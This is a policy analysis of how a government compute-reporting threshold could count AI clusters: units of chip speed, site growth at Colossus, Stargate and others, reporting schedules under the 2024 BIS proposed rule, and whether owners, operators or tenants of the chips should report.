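Even one research group may need several units. Epoch AI ranks clusters by the highest of their 32-, 16- and 8-bit speeds but calculates their energy efficiency at 16 bits. For prices, it uses bit-operations per second, the same idea as TPP. Its figures imply that chips with a combined TPP of 1.6 billion cost about $2.9 billion in early 2023 and $1.1 billion by the end of 2025, in constant dollars.

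### One mixed fleet in three units

Suppose the company's three orders had been for 40,000 H100s, 10,000 TPUv7s and 5,000 Rubins, and that all count as one cluster. The table assumes that the TPUv7 is half as fast at 16 bits as at 8, which is the usual pattern.

| | OP/s at 16 bits | OP/s at 8 bits | TPP | H100-equivalents (8-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 H100s | 3.96 × 10^19 | 7.92 × 10^19 | 633 million | 40,000 |
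| 10,000 TPUv7s | 2.28 × 10^19 | 4.55 × 10^19 | 364 million | 23,000 |
| 5,000 Rubins | 2.00 × 10^19 | 8.75 × 10^19 | 700 million | 44,200 |
| Total | 8.23 × 10^19 | 2.12 × 10^20 | 1.70 billion | 107,200 |
| Threshold | 10^20 | 10^20 | 1.6 billion | 101,000 |
| Result | Under | Over | Over | Over |

The company is 18 percent below the threshold in OP/s at 16 bits and 6 percent above it in TPP. The two measures disagree because the Rubins supply 24 percent of the total at 16 bits but 41 percent of the TPP. The company has more than twice the threshold in OP/s at 8 bits, partly because 10^20 at 8 bits is a stricter threshold that takes only 50,500 H100s to reach.

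TPP and H100-equivalents agree here because all three chips reach their highest TPP at 8 bits. If the company had bought 12,000 GB300s instead of the Rubins, it would be over the threshold in TPP, at 1.72 billion, but under it in H100-equivalents, at 93,000. If a rule let owners choose the unit, many of them could decide whether they counted as over the threshold.

### What rated speed leaves out

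All three units use the speed on the data sheet, but a chip's usefulness also depends on other things, including memory. When a model answers users, a chip can spend more time fetching parameters from memory than computing with them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the H200 as an update to the H100 whose main improvement is its memory, 141 gigabytes instead of 80. A unit based on speed barely reflects that improvement.

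Capacity for a particular workload can grow much faster than total chip speed. In November 2026 Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out long tasks in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total 8-bit speed had grown 2.6-fold.

Networking between chips also matters, especially in training. NVIDIA projects that training a very large model in a month would take a quarter as many Rubin chips as GB200 chips, which are from an earlier generation. By NVIDIA's specifications, a Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as a GB200 at 8 bits and 1.6 times as fast at 16 bits. The projection comes from the vendor and covers a type of model that suits the new system, but if it is roughly right, a 16-bit count would miss more than half of the improvement.

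No cluster runs at its rated speed, and some chips are always idle or broken. Epoch AI estimates that idle time and maintenance keep the average power use of large AI data centers at 60 to 80 percent of capacity.

A government could add limits for memory and networking. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) set a memory limit for chip exports to China. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review only if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. A rule for whole clusters would also need a way to combine the measures, perhaps by adding up the cluster's fraction of each limit.

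### Why use rated speed anyway

Rated speed is practical because an official can calculate it from a parts list, multiplying the number of each type of chip by its rating and adding the results. Achieved speed depends on the software and the job, so the official would need the owner's operating logs, and an owner near the threshold could lower the figure by temporarily running the machines inefficiently. A planned cluster, which the 2024 proposed rule also covered, has no achieved speed yet.

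Rated speed also suits the purpose of the threshold, which is to find out how much computing an owner could do. The owner can put idle chips back into use and replace broken ones. If most owners lose a similar share of their rated speed, a government can allow for the loss when it sets the threshold.

Losses that differ between types of chip are harder to account for. The 2006 formula handled a similar difference by multiplying the speed of each processor by a fixed weight, which reflected how much of its peak speed that type reached in practice. The weight was 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and 0.3 for other processors. Weights for AI chips would need regular testing, because better software can raise a chip's achieved speed long after it is sold.

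The parts list has to identify each chip exactly. Epoch AI notes that Blackwell chips in GB200 and GB300 systems are rated 10 percent higher than the standalone B200 and B300. Ratings can also change after a chip is announced. The H100's early data sheet listed the PCIe version at 1,600 trillion sparse 16-bit operations per second, but the Tübingen page lists 1,513 trillion. For TPP, BIS uses the highest speed the manufacturer claims.

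That still relies on the manufacturer's honesty. For the exports to China, BIS requires an independent American laboratory to test a sample from each shipment and confirm the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth and connection speeds. The requirement does not apply to chips that an American company buys for use in the United States.

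## When a growing cluster crosses the line

A cluster's total changes with each delivery, even when the boundary and unit are agreed. Some owners now add more than 10^20 OP/s in a single step, a few months after the last one. An aggregation rule therefore has to specify which day's total counts and how far ahead the owner must project it.

### How Colossus grew

The best-documented case is Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. The AI company xAI built it in a former Electrolux factory and later added a second Memphis site, Colossus 2. SpaceX, which Elon Musk also controls, acquired xAI in February 2026.

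The table draws on Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) and *Colossus 2* (2026), which estimate capacity from satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements. The last row comes from Epoch AI's overview of its data-center database.

| Date | Chips added | Site total (H100-equivalents) | Power for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Colossus 1** | | | |
| August 11, 2024 | first H100s | 25,000 | 35 MW |
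| September 2, 2024 | more H100s | 100,000 | 139 MW |
| February 17, 2025 | 50,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s | 200,000 | 278 MW |
| July 22, 2025 | 30,000 B200s | 276,000 | 340 MW |
| **Colossus 2** | | | |
| October 19, 2025 | 110,000 GB200s | 278,000 | 239 MW |
| April 6, 2026 | 110,000 GB300s | 556,000 | 490 MW |
| June 15, 2026 | at least 220,000 GB300s | 1,112,000 | 946 MW |
| Late November 2026 | not specified | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |

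Epoch AI calculates these totals from 8-bit speeds, but for these chips a 16-bit count gives almost the same result.

At 16 bits, 100,000 H100s have a capacity of 9.9 × 10^19 OP/s, about 1 percent below the American threshold. Another 133 eight-chip servers would make up the difference. SpaceX put the initial number of H100s in Colossus at "approximately 100,000" in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its stock market listing. Published figures therefore can't settle whether Colossus crossed the threshold in September 2024 or with a later delivery.

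SpaceX also told investors how long three of the phases took: 122 days for the first H100s, 91 for the GB200s at Colossus 2 and 64 for the first GB300s there. These figures depend on which day the count starts. Epoch AI's dates for the last two phases are more than five months apart, so the 64-day count probably began long after the GB200s were running. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* gives 122 days to build Colossus and 92 to double it, a total of 214, but its timeline shows 276 days from groundbreaking to 200,000 chips.

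Supermicro supplied servers for the first phase. Kennedy toured the site for *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster*, an article Supermicro sponsored. Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus* names Dell as a second partner, so even the first 100,000 chips may have come through more than one vendor.

### Other sites in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has grown one or two buildings at a time. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) puts its capacity at 127,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025, 255,000 in December, 509,000 in May 2026, 764,000 in September and 1,019,000 in November. Each of the eight buildings holds about 1.25 × 10^20 OP/s at 16 bits, so the first building alone crossed the threshold.

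Smaller sites cross the threshold partway through construction. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026), a log of changes to its database, shows Meta's site in Aiken rising from 78,000 to 147,000 H100-equivalents on November 5, 2026. The existing 78,000 and the added 69,000 were each below the threshold, but the total was well above it. A CoreWeave site in Denton, Texas, followed the same pattern, growing from 7,800 H100-equivalents in May 2025 to 40,000 in December and 130,000 the following February, according to Epoch AI.

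These dates are approximate. Epoch AI relied partly on the neatly parked cars outside Abilene's first building to judge that it was finished, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded the second. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) says that about 80 percent of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If Epoch AI's compute estimates have similar errors, a site that seems exactly at the threshold could easily be 25 percent below it or 35 percent above. Outsiders can tell that Colossus 2 is over the threshold, but they could not have said with much confidence which month Aiken crossed it.

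### Why owners build in stages

The electricity supply often determines how fast a cluster can grow. The Electrolux factory started with 15 megawatts of industrial power, according to Introl, about a ninth of what the first 100,000 H100s needed. At Abilene, a 200-megawatt substation could power the first two buildings, but the rest of the campus needed a larger one that was still unfinished in January 2026.

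Chips also arrive over months. Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene, began delivering racks in June 2025, and Epoch AI thinks it took about three months to fill the first building with 50,000 GB200s. SpaceX lists chip manufacturing, data centers and power generation as the main constraints on AI's growth. SpaceX is planning a chip factory with Tesla, partly in case chips run short.

Building in stages also spreads the cost. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 had cost $9.1 billion after its first phase and $35.8 billion after its third. An owner can use or rent out the early phases while it raises money for later ones. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that cloud contracts brought SpaceX's AI business $1.6 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

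Finally, an owner who waits gets better chips. If xAI had bought everything in 2024, it would have had only H100s and H200s. The GB300s it installed in 2026 are about two and a half times as fast as those chips at 8-bit or 16-bit precision.

### Stock, flow and plan

A rule can compare three different quantities with its threshold.

- **Stock** is the capacity an owner holds on a given day.
- **Flow** is the capacity it acquired over a period, such as the past year.
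- **Plan** is the capacity it expects to hold by a future date.

The stock of compute at the end of the coming period is S + A − R, where S is today's stock, A is what arrives during the period and R is what the owner retires. A flow rule uses only past values of A, while a plan rule uses an advance estimate of S + A − R.

Suppose a law required a report from anyone who bought more than 10^20 OP/s in a year, about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits. A company that bought 40,000 H100s every year would reach only about 40 percent of the threshold each year. After three years it would hold 120,000 of them, or 1.19 × 10^20 OP/s, without having had to report. If the law used calendar years, the company could reach the same total within two months by buying 60,000 chips in December and 60,000 in January. Counting purchases over any 12 consecutive months would catch those two purchases but still miss the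 company that buys 40,000 a year. The counting period can also be much shorter, as in the American banking rule that adds up a customer's cash transactions within one day.

Flow rules also produce false alarms. A company that replaces 105,000 worn-out H100s with new ones has bought more than the limit, though its stock hasn't changed. Flow rules are attractive because an official can check purchase invoices without entering the building.

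For clusters, stock is closest to what the government wants to know, and large owners can calculate it. SpaceX already publishes a stock figure, which it calls nameplate compute draw. This is the number of chips installed at the end of a period multiplied by the power each one needs. It rose from 0.4 gigawatts in mid-2025 to 1.0 at the end of March 2026 and 1.4 in mid-2026. By the end of September it was 1.7 gigawatts, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026). SpaceX measures power, but it could calculate OP/s from the same list of chips.

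With a snapshot on a known date, an owner near the threshold can arrange to be below it that day. Using the highest total during the period avoids this.

### The proposed rule's timetable

The 2024 proposed rule combined past activity with plans. Under the text that BIS published in the Federal Register, a company would have gone through these steps:

1. It checks four times a year whether it has acquired, developed or come into possession of a cluster above the threshold, or plans to within six months. If so, it emails BIS by April 15, July 15, October 15 or January 15.
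2. BIS replies with questions. The rule sets no deadline for BIS.
3. The company answers within 30 calendar days.
4. If BIS finds a filing incomplete, the company has 14 days to correct it. If BIS wants an answer clarified, the company has seven days and can ask for more.
5. When the company has nothing new to report, it sends an affirmation on the next notification date. After seven of these in a row it can stop until it has a new activity.

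The notices are three months apart and cover the next six months, so a plan made early enough appears in two of them before it is carried out. BIS was slightly inconsistent about when the six months end. For the first quarter, the end date is September 30 in the preamble, which starts from the end of the quarter, and October 15 in the rule's own example, which starts from the notice.

The questions BIS had to ask were all about AI models. None covered a cluster's location or capacity, although Executive Order 14110 required companies to report both. The list was a minimum, so BIS could have added questions about chips and delivery dates.

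### A worked timeline

For example, a company might hold 60,000 H100s at the start of the year, with another 25,000 due in May and plans to add 20,000 in August. All of them would form one cluster under the network test. At 16-bit precision, the 105,000 chips would total about 1.04 × 10^20 OP/s.

| Notice due | Looks ahead to | Chips held | Chips expected | Expected capacity (OP/s) | What the company does |
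|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 15 | July 15 | 60,000 | 85,000 | 8.41 × 10^19 | Nothing |
| April 15 | October 15 | 60,000 | 105,000 | 1.04 × 10^20 | Reports the planned crossing |
| July 15 | January 15 | 85,000 | 105,000 | 1.04 × 10^20 | Reports it again |
| October 15 | April 15 | 105,000 | 105,000 | 1.04 × 10^20 | Reports the crossing in August |

The first notice is due on April 15, when the company is still 41 percent below the threshold and neither delivery has arrived. If BIS sent its questions that day, it would have the answers by May 15, about three months before the company crosses the threshold. If the company bought nothing more, it would send its first affirmation the following January and its seventh in July of the year after that.

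This assumes that the company had decided on the August purchase by April 15. If it decided on July 20 instead, BIS would first hear about the cluster on October 15, up to two and a half months after the cluster came into existence. A company could go from decision to working cluster within weeks if chips were readily available. According to Nvidia, xAI began training on Colossus 19 days after the first rack arrived.

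The dates also depend on what counts as crossing. Chips still in crates have no network connection, so they can't yet be part of a cluster under the network test. If the August chips took three months to install, as at Abilene, the cluster would cross the line in November. The crossing would then fall outside the April notice, which covers only the period through October 15, and the first report would be due in July. A rule should therefore specify which event counts as crossing, such as delivery or the first day the chips can run.

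### Does adding chips count as acquiring a cluster?

BIS's wording covers "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of a computing cluster" above the threshold. The company in the timeline could argue that it did none of these things, because it acquired 25,000 chips and then 20,000, and nobody sold it a large cluster.

This argument is weak. "Developing" a large cluster naturally includes expanding a smaller one, and in August the company possesses a large cluster that it did not have in July. The narrow reading would also exempt almost every owner, because owners assemble large clusters from many deliveries.

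The wording causes more trouble once a cluster is above the threshold. Executive Order 14110 applied to anyone who acquired, developed or *possessed* a large cluster, and possession continues for as long as the owner keeps the machines. The BIS rule refers instead to "coming into possession", which happens once, so a company that was already above the threshold when the rule took effect would not fit that description. BIS probably meant to include such companies, since the preamble mentions those that "have developed" large clusters, but that phrase is missing from the rule itself.

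It is also unclear whether an owner is still "developing" a cluster when it expands one that is already above the threshold. If expansion counts, the owner of a site like Abilene has something new to report in most quarters. Otherwise, BIS might have learned about the first building there but never about an eightfold expansion.

A stock test would remove most of the doubt. The rule could apply to anyone who holds, or expects to hold within six months, a cluster above 10^20 OP/s. The number of purchases and the size of the last one would then not matter.

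### Plans that change

Even announced plans for data centers are unreliable. OpenAI had intended to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but decided to put that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft has since taken on a 900-megawatt site next door (Epoch AI, survey of the Stargate sites). Plans can also grow quickly. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) reports that SpaceX raised its 2027 target from 10 gigawatts to about 13 within two months.

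BIS did not say how firm a plan had to be. A company could defend a budget forecast, a board decision, an option to buy or a signed order as the point at which its plan began. The proposed rule defines "knowledge" by reference to the export control regulations, where it includes awareness of a high probability that something will happen, but the word does not appear in the reporting duty. BIS could have applied this knowledge standard to clusters, so that a company would report once it knew it was highly likely to cross the threshold.

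A signed order is easier to verify, but a company that wanted to delay its report could leave its orders unsigned until shortly before delivery, especially if it had an informal understanding with the vendor. The probability standard handles that case better but leads to more arguments about what the company knew. A government could use both standards and require a report as soon as either one is met.

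Reporting a cluster that nobody ends up building does little harm, since the next notice can correct it. Delays do not matter much either. If the August chips in the timeline slipped to November, the July notice would still cover them. Leaving out a plan that goes ahead is a more serious mistake, which is a reason to set a fairly low standard for what counts as a plan.

### Joining clusters and retiring chips

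A cluster can cross the threshold without any purchase. The company with three halls would cross it by connecting hall C to the other two. A rule based on purchases would not cover this. Under the 2024 proposed rule, connecting the halls would probably count as "developing" a cluster, so the company would have to include network projects as well as chip orders in its six-month plan.

Owners sometimes plan sites together from the start. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) describes Amazon's Project Rainier as a single AI data center spread over three states.

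Retiring chips lowers the total. If the company with 110,000 H100s scrapped 12,000 of the oldest before its last order arrived, it would end with 98,000 chips and 9.70 × 10^19 OP/s, and its stock would never have crossed the line. If it scrapped them a week after the order arrived, its stock would have crossed briefly. But if it replaced those 12,000 with GB200s, it would still have 110,000 chips, and their total would be 1.27 × 10^20 OP/s.

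Some reductions are temporary. Epoch AI lowered its estimate for Colossus 1 from 276,000 to 209,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025, when xAI had removed some of the chillers and a new substation was not yet connected. Epoch restored the higher figure in November. A 24 percent drop like this would take a cluster of 1.2 × 10^20 OP/s below the threshold for about seven weeks, probably without any chips being removed. The sensible course is to count chips until the owner sells, scraps or moves them, even if some temporarily cannot run. A government could also set a lower threshold for ending the reporting requirement, such as 8 × 10^19 OP/s, so that owners near the line would not keep moving in and out of it.

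BIS would not have learned from the affirmations that a cluster had been retired. A company would have affirmed only that it had no new activities, which would be true whether the cluster was running at full capacity or had been dismantled. After seven quarters, BIS would have heard nothing further in either case.

### When further growth needs a new report

Once an owner has reported, the rule must define when the reported figure is out of date. A fixed step is easy to apply. With a step of 10^20 OP/s, an owner would report again each time it added about 101,000 H100-equivalents. That addition would double a site just over the threshold but expand Colossus 2, at its present size, by only 7 percent. A site that grew smoothly from the threshold to the present size of Colossus 2 would file 13 further reports.

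A percentage trigger scales with the size of the site. If owners had to report growth of 50 percent since their last report, the owner of the same site would file six more reports. The drawback is that very large additions can go unreported. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, grew from 686,000 to 818,000 H100-equivalents in October 2026. This was an increase of only 19 percent, but the added chips would have exceeded the threshold as a separate cluster. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) projects that the site will reach 1,746,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

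Reporting on fixed dates is the simplest option for everyone, because nobody has to monitor growth between dates. But it requires reports even when nothing has changed, and it delays reports of large expansions. The best arrangement may be to require a report whenever capacity grows by a set percentage, plus one report a year to capture retired hardware and slow growth. If the government wants to know about every new block of training capacity, though, it needs to require a report each time capacity grows by a fixed amount and accept the extra paperwork.

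### The dispute over quarterly reports

BIS chose a regular reporting schedule and asked for comments on how often reports should be due. Three business groups objected on October 11, 2024, the last day for comments: the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024).

They complained mainly about the work involved. BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year, divided among its upper figure of 15 companies, came to 333 hours each, or 83 per quarterly report. All three groups said the true number would be much higher, citing their members' experience or the complexity of the questions. The Chamber said a company would have to coordinate its lawyers with the teams that run its computing infrastructure, build and test its models, and forecast customers' needs. The 333 hours is closer to BIS's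 minimum than to its maximum, as the Chamber called it, because the same 5,000 hours divided among five companies would be 1,000 each.

The groups also doubted that BIS could use so much information. CCIA warned that the agency would have to review large amounts rapidly, and SIIA thought the volume could make the information less valuable. SIIA was also concerned about start-ups. CCIA and SIIA asked for reports once or twice a year, while the Chamber would accept only annual ones. CCIA also wanted 60 days to answer questions.

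All three asked whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster it had already reported. CCIA proposed that the company simply affirm that the cluster was still operating. This would have been more useful to BIS than BIS's own affirmation because it would have shown that the machines were still there.

The complaint about hours is plausible, but it matters less for clusters than for models. Epoch AI estimates that the first 100,000 chips at Colossus cost $5.3 billion. If reporting took ten times as long as BIS expected, at $500 an hour, it would cost about $1.7 million a year, or 0.03 percent of the cost of those chips. Few start-ups own a cluster this large. Most of the work would also go into the questions about training and testing, since owners need a chip count for their own purposes anyway. SpaceX, for example, already reports its installed capacity to investors every quarter.

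The case for frequent reports is that sites grow quickly. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. With annual notices each January, BIS would have learned of 255,000 H100-equivalents at Abilene in 2026, and the next notice would report about a million. Notices every six months would have added the July figure of 509,000. Quarterly notices would also have added a new figure in October, while the April notice would have repeated January's. At Colossus 2, where capacity quadrupled between January and July, only the April notice would have shown the halfway point.

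Notices also have to be frequent enough for the period they look ahead. In the worked timeline, quarterly notices give BIS its first warning in April, four months before the August delivery. With notices only in January and July, the first warning comes in July, late but still before the delivery. With annual notices each January, the first report comes five months after the crossing, because the previous January's notice looked ahead only to July 15. An annual schedule would need a look-ahead of at least 12 months, and companies' plans that far out are much less reliable.

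CCIA's 60-day response period would do less damage. Even if the company in the timeline took the full 60 days to answer questions sent on April 15, BIS would have the answers by mid-June. A reasonable compromise would be to require a short quarterly notice of chips held and expected, and to ask the longer questions about models once a year. This would give the industry groups most of the relief they wanted and still let BIS see a site like Colossus 2 while it was growing.

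## Whose compute is counted

Someone has to file each report. In the examples so far, one company bought, ran and used its chips, but these roles often belong to different companies. The owner holds legal title to the chips. The operator has physical charge of the machines and keeps them running. The tenant rents capacity and decides what work it does. The controller can direct any of these companies, usually because it holds most of their shares.

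Suppose a cloud company runs 110,000 H100s in one hall. It owns 70,000 of them and leases the other 40,000 from a finance company. A developer rents 90,000 from the cloud company, which keeps 20,000 for its own work. One holding company owns both the cloud company and the developer. At 16-bit precision, it takes about 101,000 H100s to reach the American threshold of 10^20 OP/s.

| Counted by | Totals (H100s) | Result |
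|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Cloud company 70,000, finance company 40,000 | Both under |
| Operation | Cloud company 110,000 | Over |
| Use | Developer 90,000, cloud company 20,000 | Both under |
| Control of the owners | Holding company 70,000 | Under |
| Control of the operators or users | Holding company 110,000 | Over |

The holding company has no chips of its own, so counting by control works only when combined with one of the other measures. Drafters of a rule have to choose whether to count compute by ownership, operation or use, and then decide whether to add together the compute of companies in the same group.

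The choice between counting compute by owner and by user matters most for the largest developers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.19 million, but both own very little of that hardware. A count by owner would assign nearly all of it to cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle.

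### Who had to report under the 2024 proposed rule

The duty to report fell on each "covered U.S. person", which the Federal Register text defines as US citizens, lawful permanent residents, individuals located in the United States, and entities organized under US law, "including foreign branches". An American company's London branch would be covered because a branch is part of the company that opened it, but a London subsidiary would not be, because it is a separate British company. A Canadian corporation that directly owned a data center in Texas would also fall outside the definition, because BIS applied the location criterion only to individuals.

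BIS defined "company" as "a corporation, partnership, association, or any other organized group of persons", plus its legal successors and representatives. Neither definition has a clause that adds a company's chips to those of its parent, subsidiaries or sister companies.

The phrase "organized group of persons" probably doesn't cover a corporate group as a whole, although a lawyer could argue that it does because American law often treats corporations as persons. BIS gave universities and research centers as examples, which suggests that it wanted to include bodies other than ordinary businesses, not to combine corporations with each other. An entity must also be organized under US law to be covered. The members of a corporate group meet this requirement, but the group as a whole usually has no legal existence.

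The rule's verbs (acquiring, developing, coming into possession) also affect who has to report. A buyer acquires chips even if another company runs them, and a company that leases machines for its own building comes into possession of them without buying any, so both might have to report the same cluster. An ordinary cloud customer neither acquires the machines it uses nor comes into possession of them.

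### A parent with two subsidiaries

Suppose a parent company has two American subsidiaries in adjoining halls. One owns 60,000 H100s (5.94 × 10^19 OP/s) and the other owns 50,000 (4.95 × 10^19). A 400 Gbit/s link joins the halls, so they count as one cluster under the network test. That cluster has 1.09 × 10^20 OP/s, 9 percent above the threshold, but each subsidiary possesses only part of it.

BIS defined a cluster by its machines and their connections, without requiring that the machines have the same owner, and did not say whether a company that possesses only part of a cluster must report it. If it must, both subsidiaries would have to report, and so would two unrelated companies with linked machines in a shared building, even though neither might know how many chips the other had. Otherwise, neither subsidiary would have to report. The parent might still have to if it counted as "developing"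 the whole cluster, but a parent that wanted to avoid reporting could say that each subsidiary had made its own plans.

An affiliate clause would settle this. It could add together the capacity of all companies controlled by the same parent, with control defined as holding more than half of the votes. The parent's total would then be 110,000 H100s, however many subsidiaries it created. The FRONTIER Act would add up affiliates' spending in a similar way.

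### A joint venture

The clause would also have to deal with companies that have more than one parent. Suppose companies A and B each own 40,000 H100s, and each owns half of a joint venture that owns another 80,000. Fast links connect all 160,000 chips.

| How the clause treats the joint venture | A's total | B's total | Who reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts it only for a parent with more than half | 40,000 | 40,000 | Nobody |
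| Counts each parent's percentage share | 80,000 | 80,000 | Nobody |
| Counts all of it for any parent with at least half | 120,000 | 120,000 | A and B |

Only the last method leads to a report, and it produces two, which add up to 240,000 chips although the cluster has only 160,000. That error is tolerable if both reports name the joint venture, because an official can then subtract the 80,000 chips counted twice. Under the other methods, the official receives no report of the cluster, even though it exceeds the threshold by more than 50%.

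Under the majority method, a small change in ownership can greatly change a company's total. If A raised its stake to 51 percent, its total would rise from 40,000 to 120,000 under that method, but by only 800 under the percentage method.

### Chips that a financing vehicle owns

Some AI companies use chips owned by a financing vehicle, a company that investors set up to buy equipment and lease it out. According to Apollo's *GPU Lease Financing to Support xAI's Second Data Center* (2026), Valor Compute Infrastructure, a fund managed by the investment firm Valor Equity Partners, arranged to buy $5.4 billion of equipment, including Nvidia GB200s, and lease it to an xAI subsidiary. Nvidia is one of the fund's investors.

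Apollo's *VCI Asset Holdings 2* summarizes a February 2026 transaction with the same total. It worked as follows:

1. Investors led by Valor put $1.9 billion into a new company, VCI Asset Holdings 2 LLC.
2. Lenders led by Apollo provided another $3.5 billion.
3. The new company bought chips directly from the manufacturer.
4. It leased them to SpaceX for five years on a "triple net" basis, which normally means that the lessee pays for taxes, insurance and upkeep.
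5. SpaceX, which had just acquired xAI, guaranteed the lease.

Epoch AI puts the price of GB200 racks at less than $50,000 per chip, including networking. Spending all $5.4 billion on these racks would therefore buy at least 108,000 GB200s, or about 270,000 H100-equivalents. That is well over twice the threshold, and the company that owned them would not need to operate any computers. At $50,000 per chip, three vehicles with $1.8 billion each could each own 36,000 GB200s, which is about 10 percent below the threshold.

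Such a split would do little to hide the chips under the 2024 proposed rule, because the lessee would come into possession of all 108,000. A rule that counted only owners would miss them, because each vehicle would acquire less than a reportable cluster. This matters in practice, since SpaceX's *S-1/A* filing lists three leases between Valor and the same xAI subsidiary, with total payments of about $20.2 billion.

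Even the meaning of "owner" is uncertain here. SpaceX told investors in the same filing that "we also own and operate the physical compute infrastructure" for its models. *Elon Musk’s best friend could make more than $100 billion* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that SpaceX's auditor, PwC, concluded that the xAI subsidiary had kept effective control of the chips, so PwC treated the leases as loans with the chips as collateral. Epoch AI likewise assigns Colossus 2 to xAI "for simplicity", although outside investors own part of it.

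According to Roytburg, the subsidiary sells chips to Valor and leases them back, but according to Apollo's summary, the vehicle buys them from the manufacturer. An official checking sales records would find the AI company's name under the first arrangement and the vehicle's name under the second.

PwC's approach would suit an aggregation rule, because a government wants to know who effectively controls the compute more than who holds legal title to it. The approach is harder to apply when a third company runs the machines. Quartz (2026) reports that a vehicle set up by an Apollo unit is buying chips and leasing them to Anthropic, as part of a $35 billion financing for more than a gigawatt of capacity. The chips are planned for sites that involve Fluidstack, a data center company. If Fluidstack runs the machines, the vehicle owns them, Fluidstack possesses them and Anthropic uses them.

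### One tenant, four clouds

A developer that rents chips can use a large amount of compute without possessing any of it. Suppose a developer rents 30,000 H100s from each of four cloud companies. It can use 120,000 chips, with a combined 1.19 × 10^20 OP/s, but it possesses no cluster and has nothing to report under the cluster part of the 2024 proposed rule.

Each cloud would compare its own connected machines with the threshold. A cloud with 200,000 H100s in one cluster would report 200,000, and one with 60,000 would report nothing. BIS did not require clouds to list their tenants, so no report would have to include the figure of 120,000.

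Extending the rule to anyone who "uses" a large cluster would fix this only if the rule also added up capacity at unconnected sites. Unless fast links connect the four blocks of chips, they count as four clusters of 2.97 × 10^19 OP/s each under the network test.

The model part of the proposed rule would cover some of these tenants, because its threshold of 10^26 operations per training run applied regardless of who owned the chips. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 120,000 H100s would reach that threshold in about 24 days, if the developer could use all four blocks for one model. But a developer that used the same capacity for many smaller runs, or for serving users, would still not have to report anything.

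Possession is less clear when a customer rents dedicated machines. A customer that takes over a whole building and runs its machines arguably possesses them, while one that rents virtual machines by the hour does not. Many contracts fall between these two cases, and BIS gave no test for them.

### Whether tenants should count

The case for counting tenants is that a government wants to know who can do large computing jobs, and a developer with a firm rental contract can train the same model as one that owns its chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 17 times as many at the end of 2025. The 2023 figure was almost exactly the threshold President Biden had set two months earlier. A rule that counted only owned chips could have missed all the growth since then.

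One objection is double counting. If a cloud and its tenant both report the same 120,000 chips, an official who adds the reports together gets 240,000. Chains of rentals make this worse. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, Microsoft obtains some of its capacity from smaller clouds and rents it out again, so three companies could report the same chip.

The solution is to keep separate totals for owners and users, as Epoch AI does in its data. A company's user total would be the capacity it owns, plus what it rents from others, minus what it rents out. The table applies this to the four-cloud example, assuming each cloud uses whatever it does not rent to the developer.

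| Company | Owns | Rents from others | Rents out | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud A | 200,000 | 0 | 30,000 | 170,000 |
| Cloud B | 150,000 | 0 | 30,000 | 120,000 |
| Cloud C | 90,000 | 0 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| Cloud D | 60,000 | 0 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Developer | 0 | 120,000 | 0 | 120,000 |
| Total | 500,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 | 500,000 |

Both totals come to 500,000, because every chip that one company rents out is rented by another. Clouds A and B are over the threshold under either count, but the developer is over it only when chips are counted by user. A cloud that resells rented chips adds them in one column and subtracts them in another, so they do not increase its total.

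Short leases are harder to deal with. SpaceX's contract to supply Anthropic, which SpaceWar values at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, lets either side withdraw on 90 days' notice. Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO* quotes Elon Musk as calling it a 180-day lease with a 90-day cancellation notice after that. A rule that counted only leases with a firm term of six months or more could exclude one of the largest rentals in the industry, because 180 days is a few days short of six months.

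Averaging capacity over a quarter would not work well either. A developer that rented 120,000 H100s for 30 days out of 90 would average 40,000, far below the threshold. Yet at 40 percent of rated speed, those chips could perform 1.2 × 10^26 operations in the 30 days. As with owned chips, using the highest total in the quarter would be safer, including chips on leases that the tenant could soon cancel.

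It can be unclear who is using a shared machine. The large cloud companies host models from developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic for the cloud companies' customers. When a bank sends a question to one of these models, the bank, the developer and the cloud company could each be considered the chip's user. A workable rule would count capacity toward a customer's total only if a contract reserves it for that customer, and leave the rest in the cloud company's total. A developer could try to avoid the rule by renting without reservations, but it would struggle to get 120,000 chips that way while chips are scarce.

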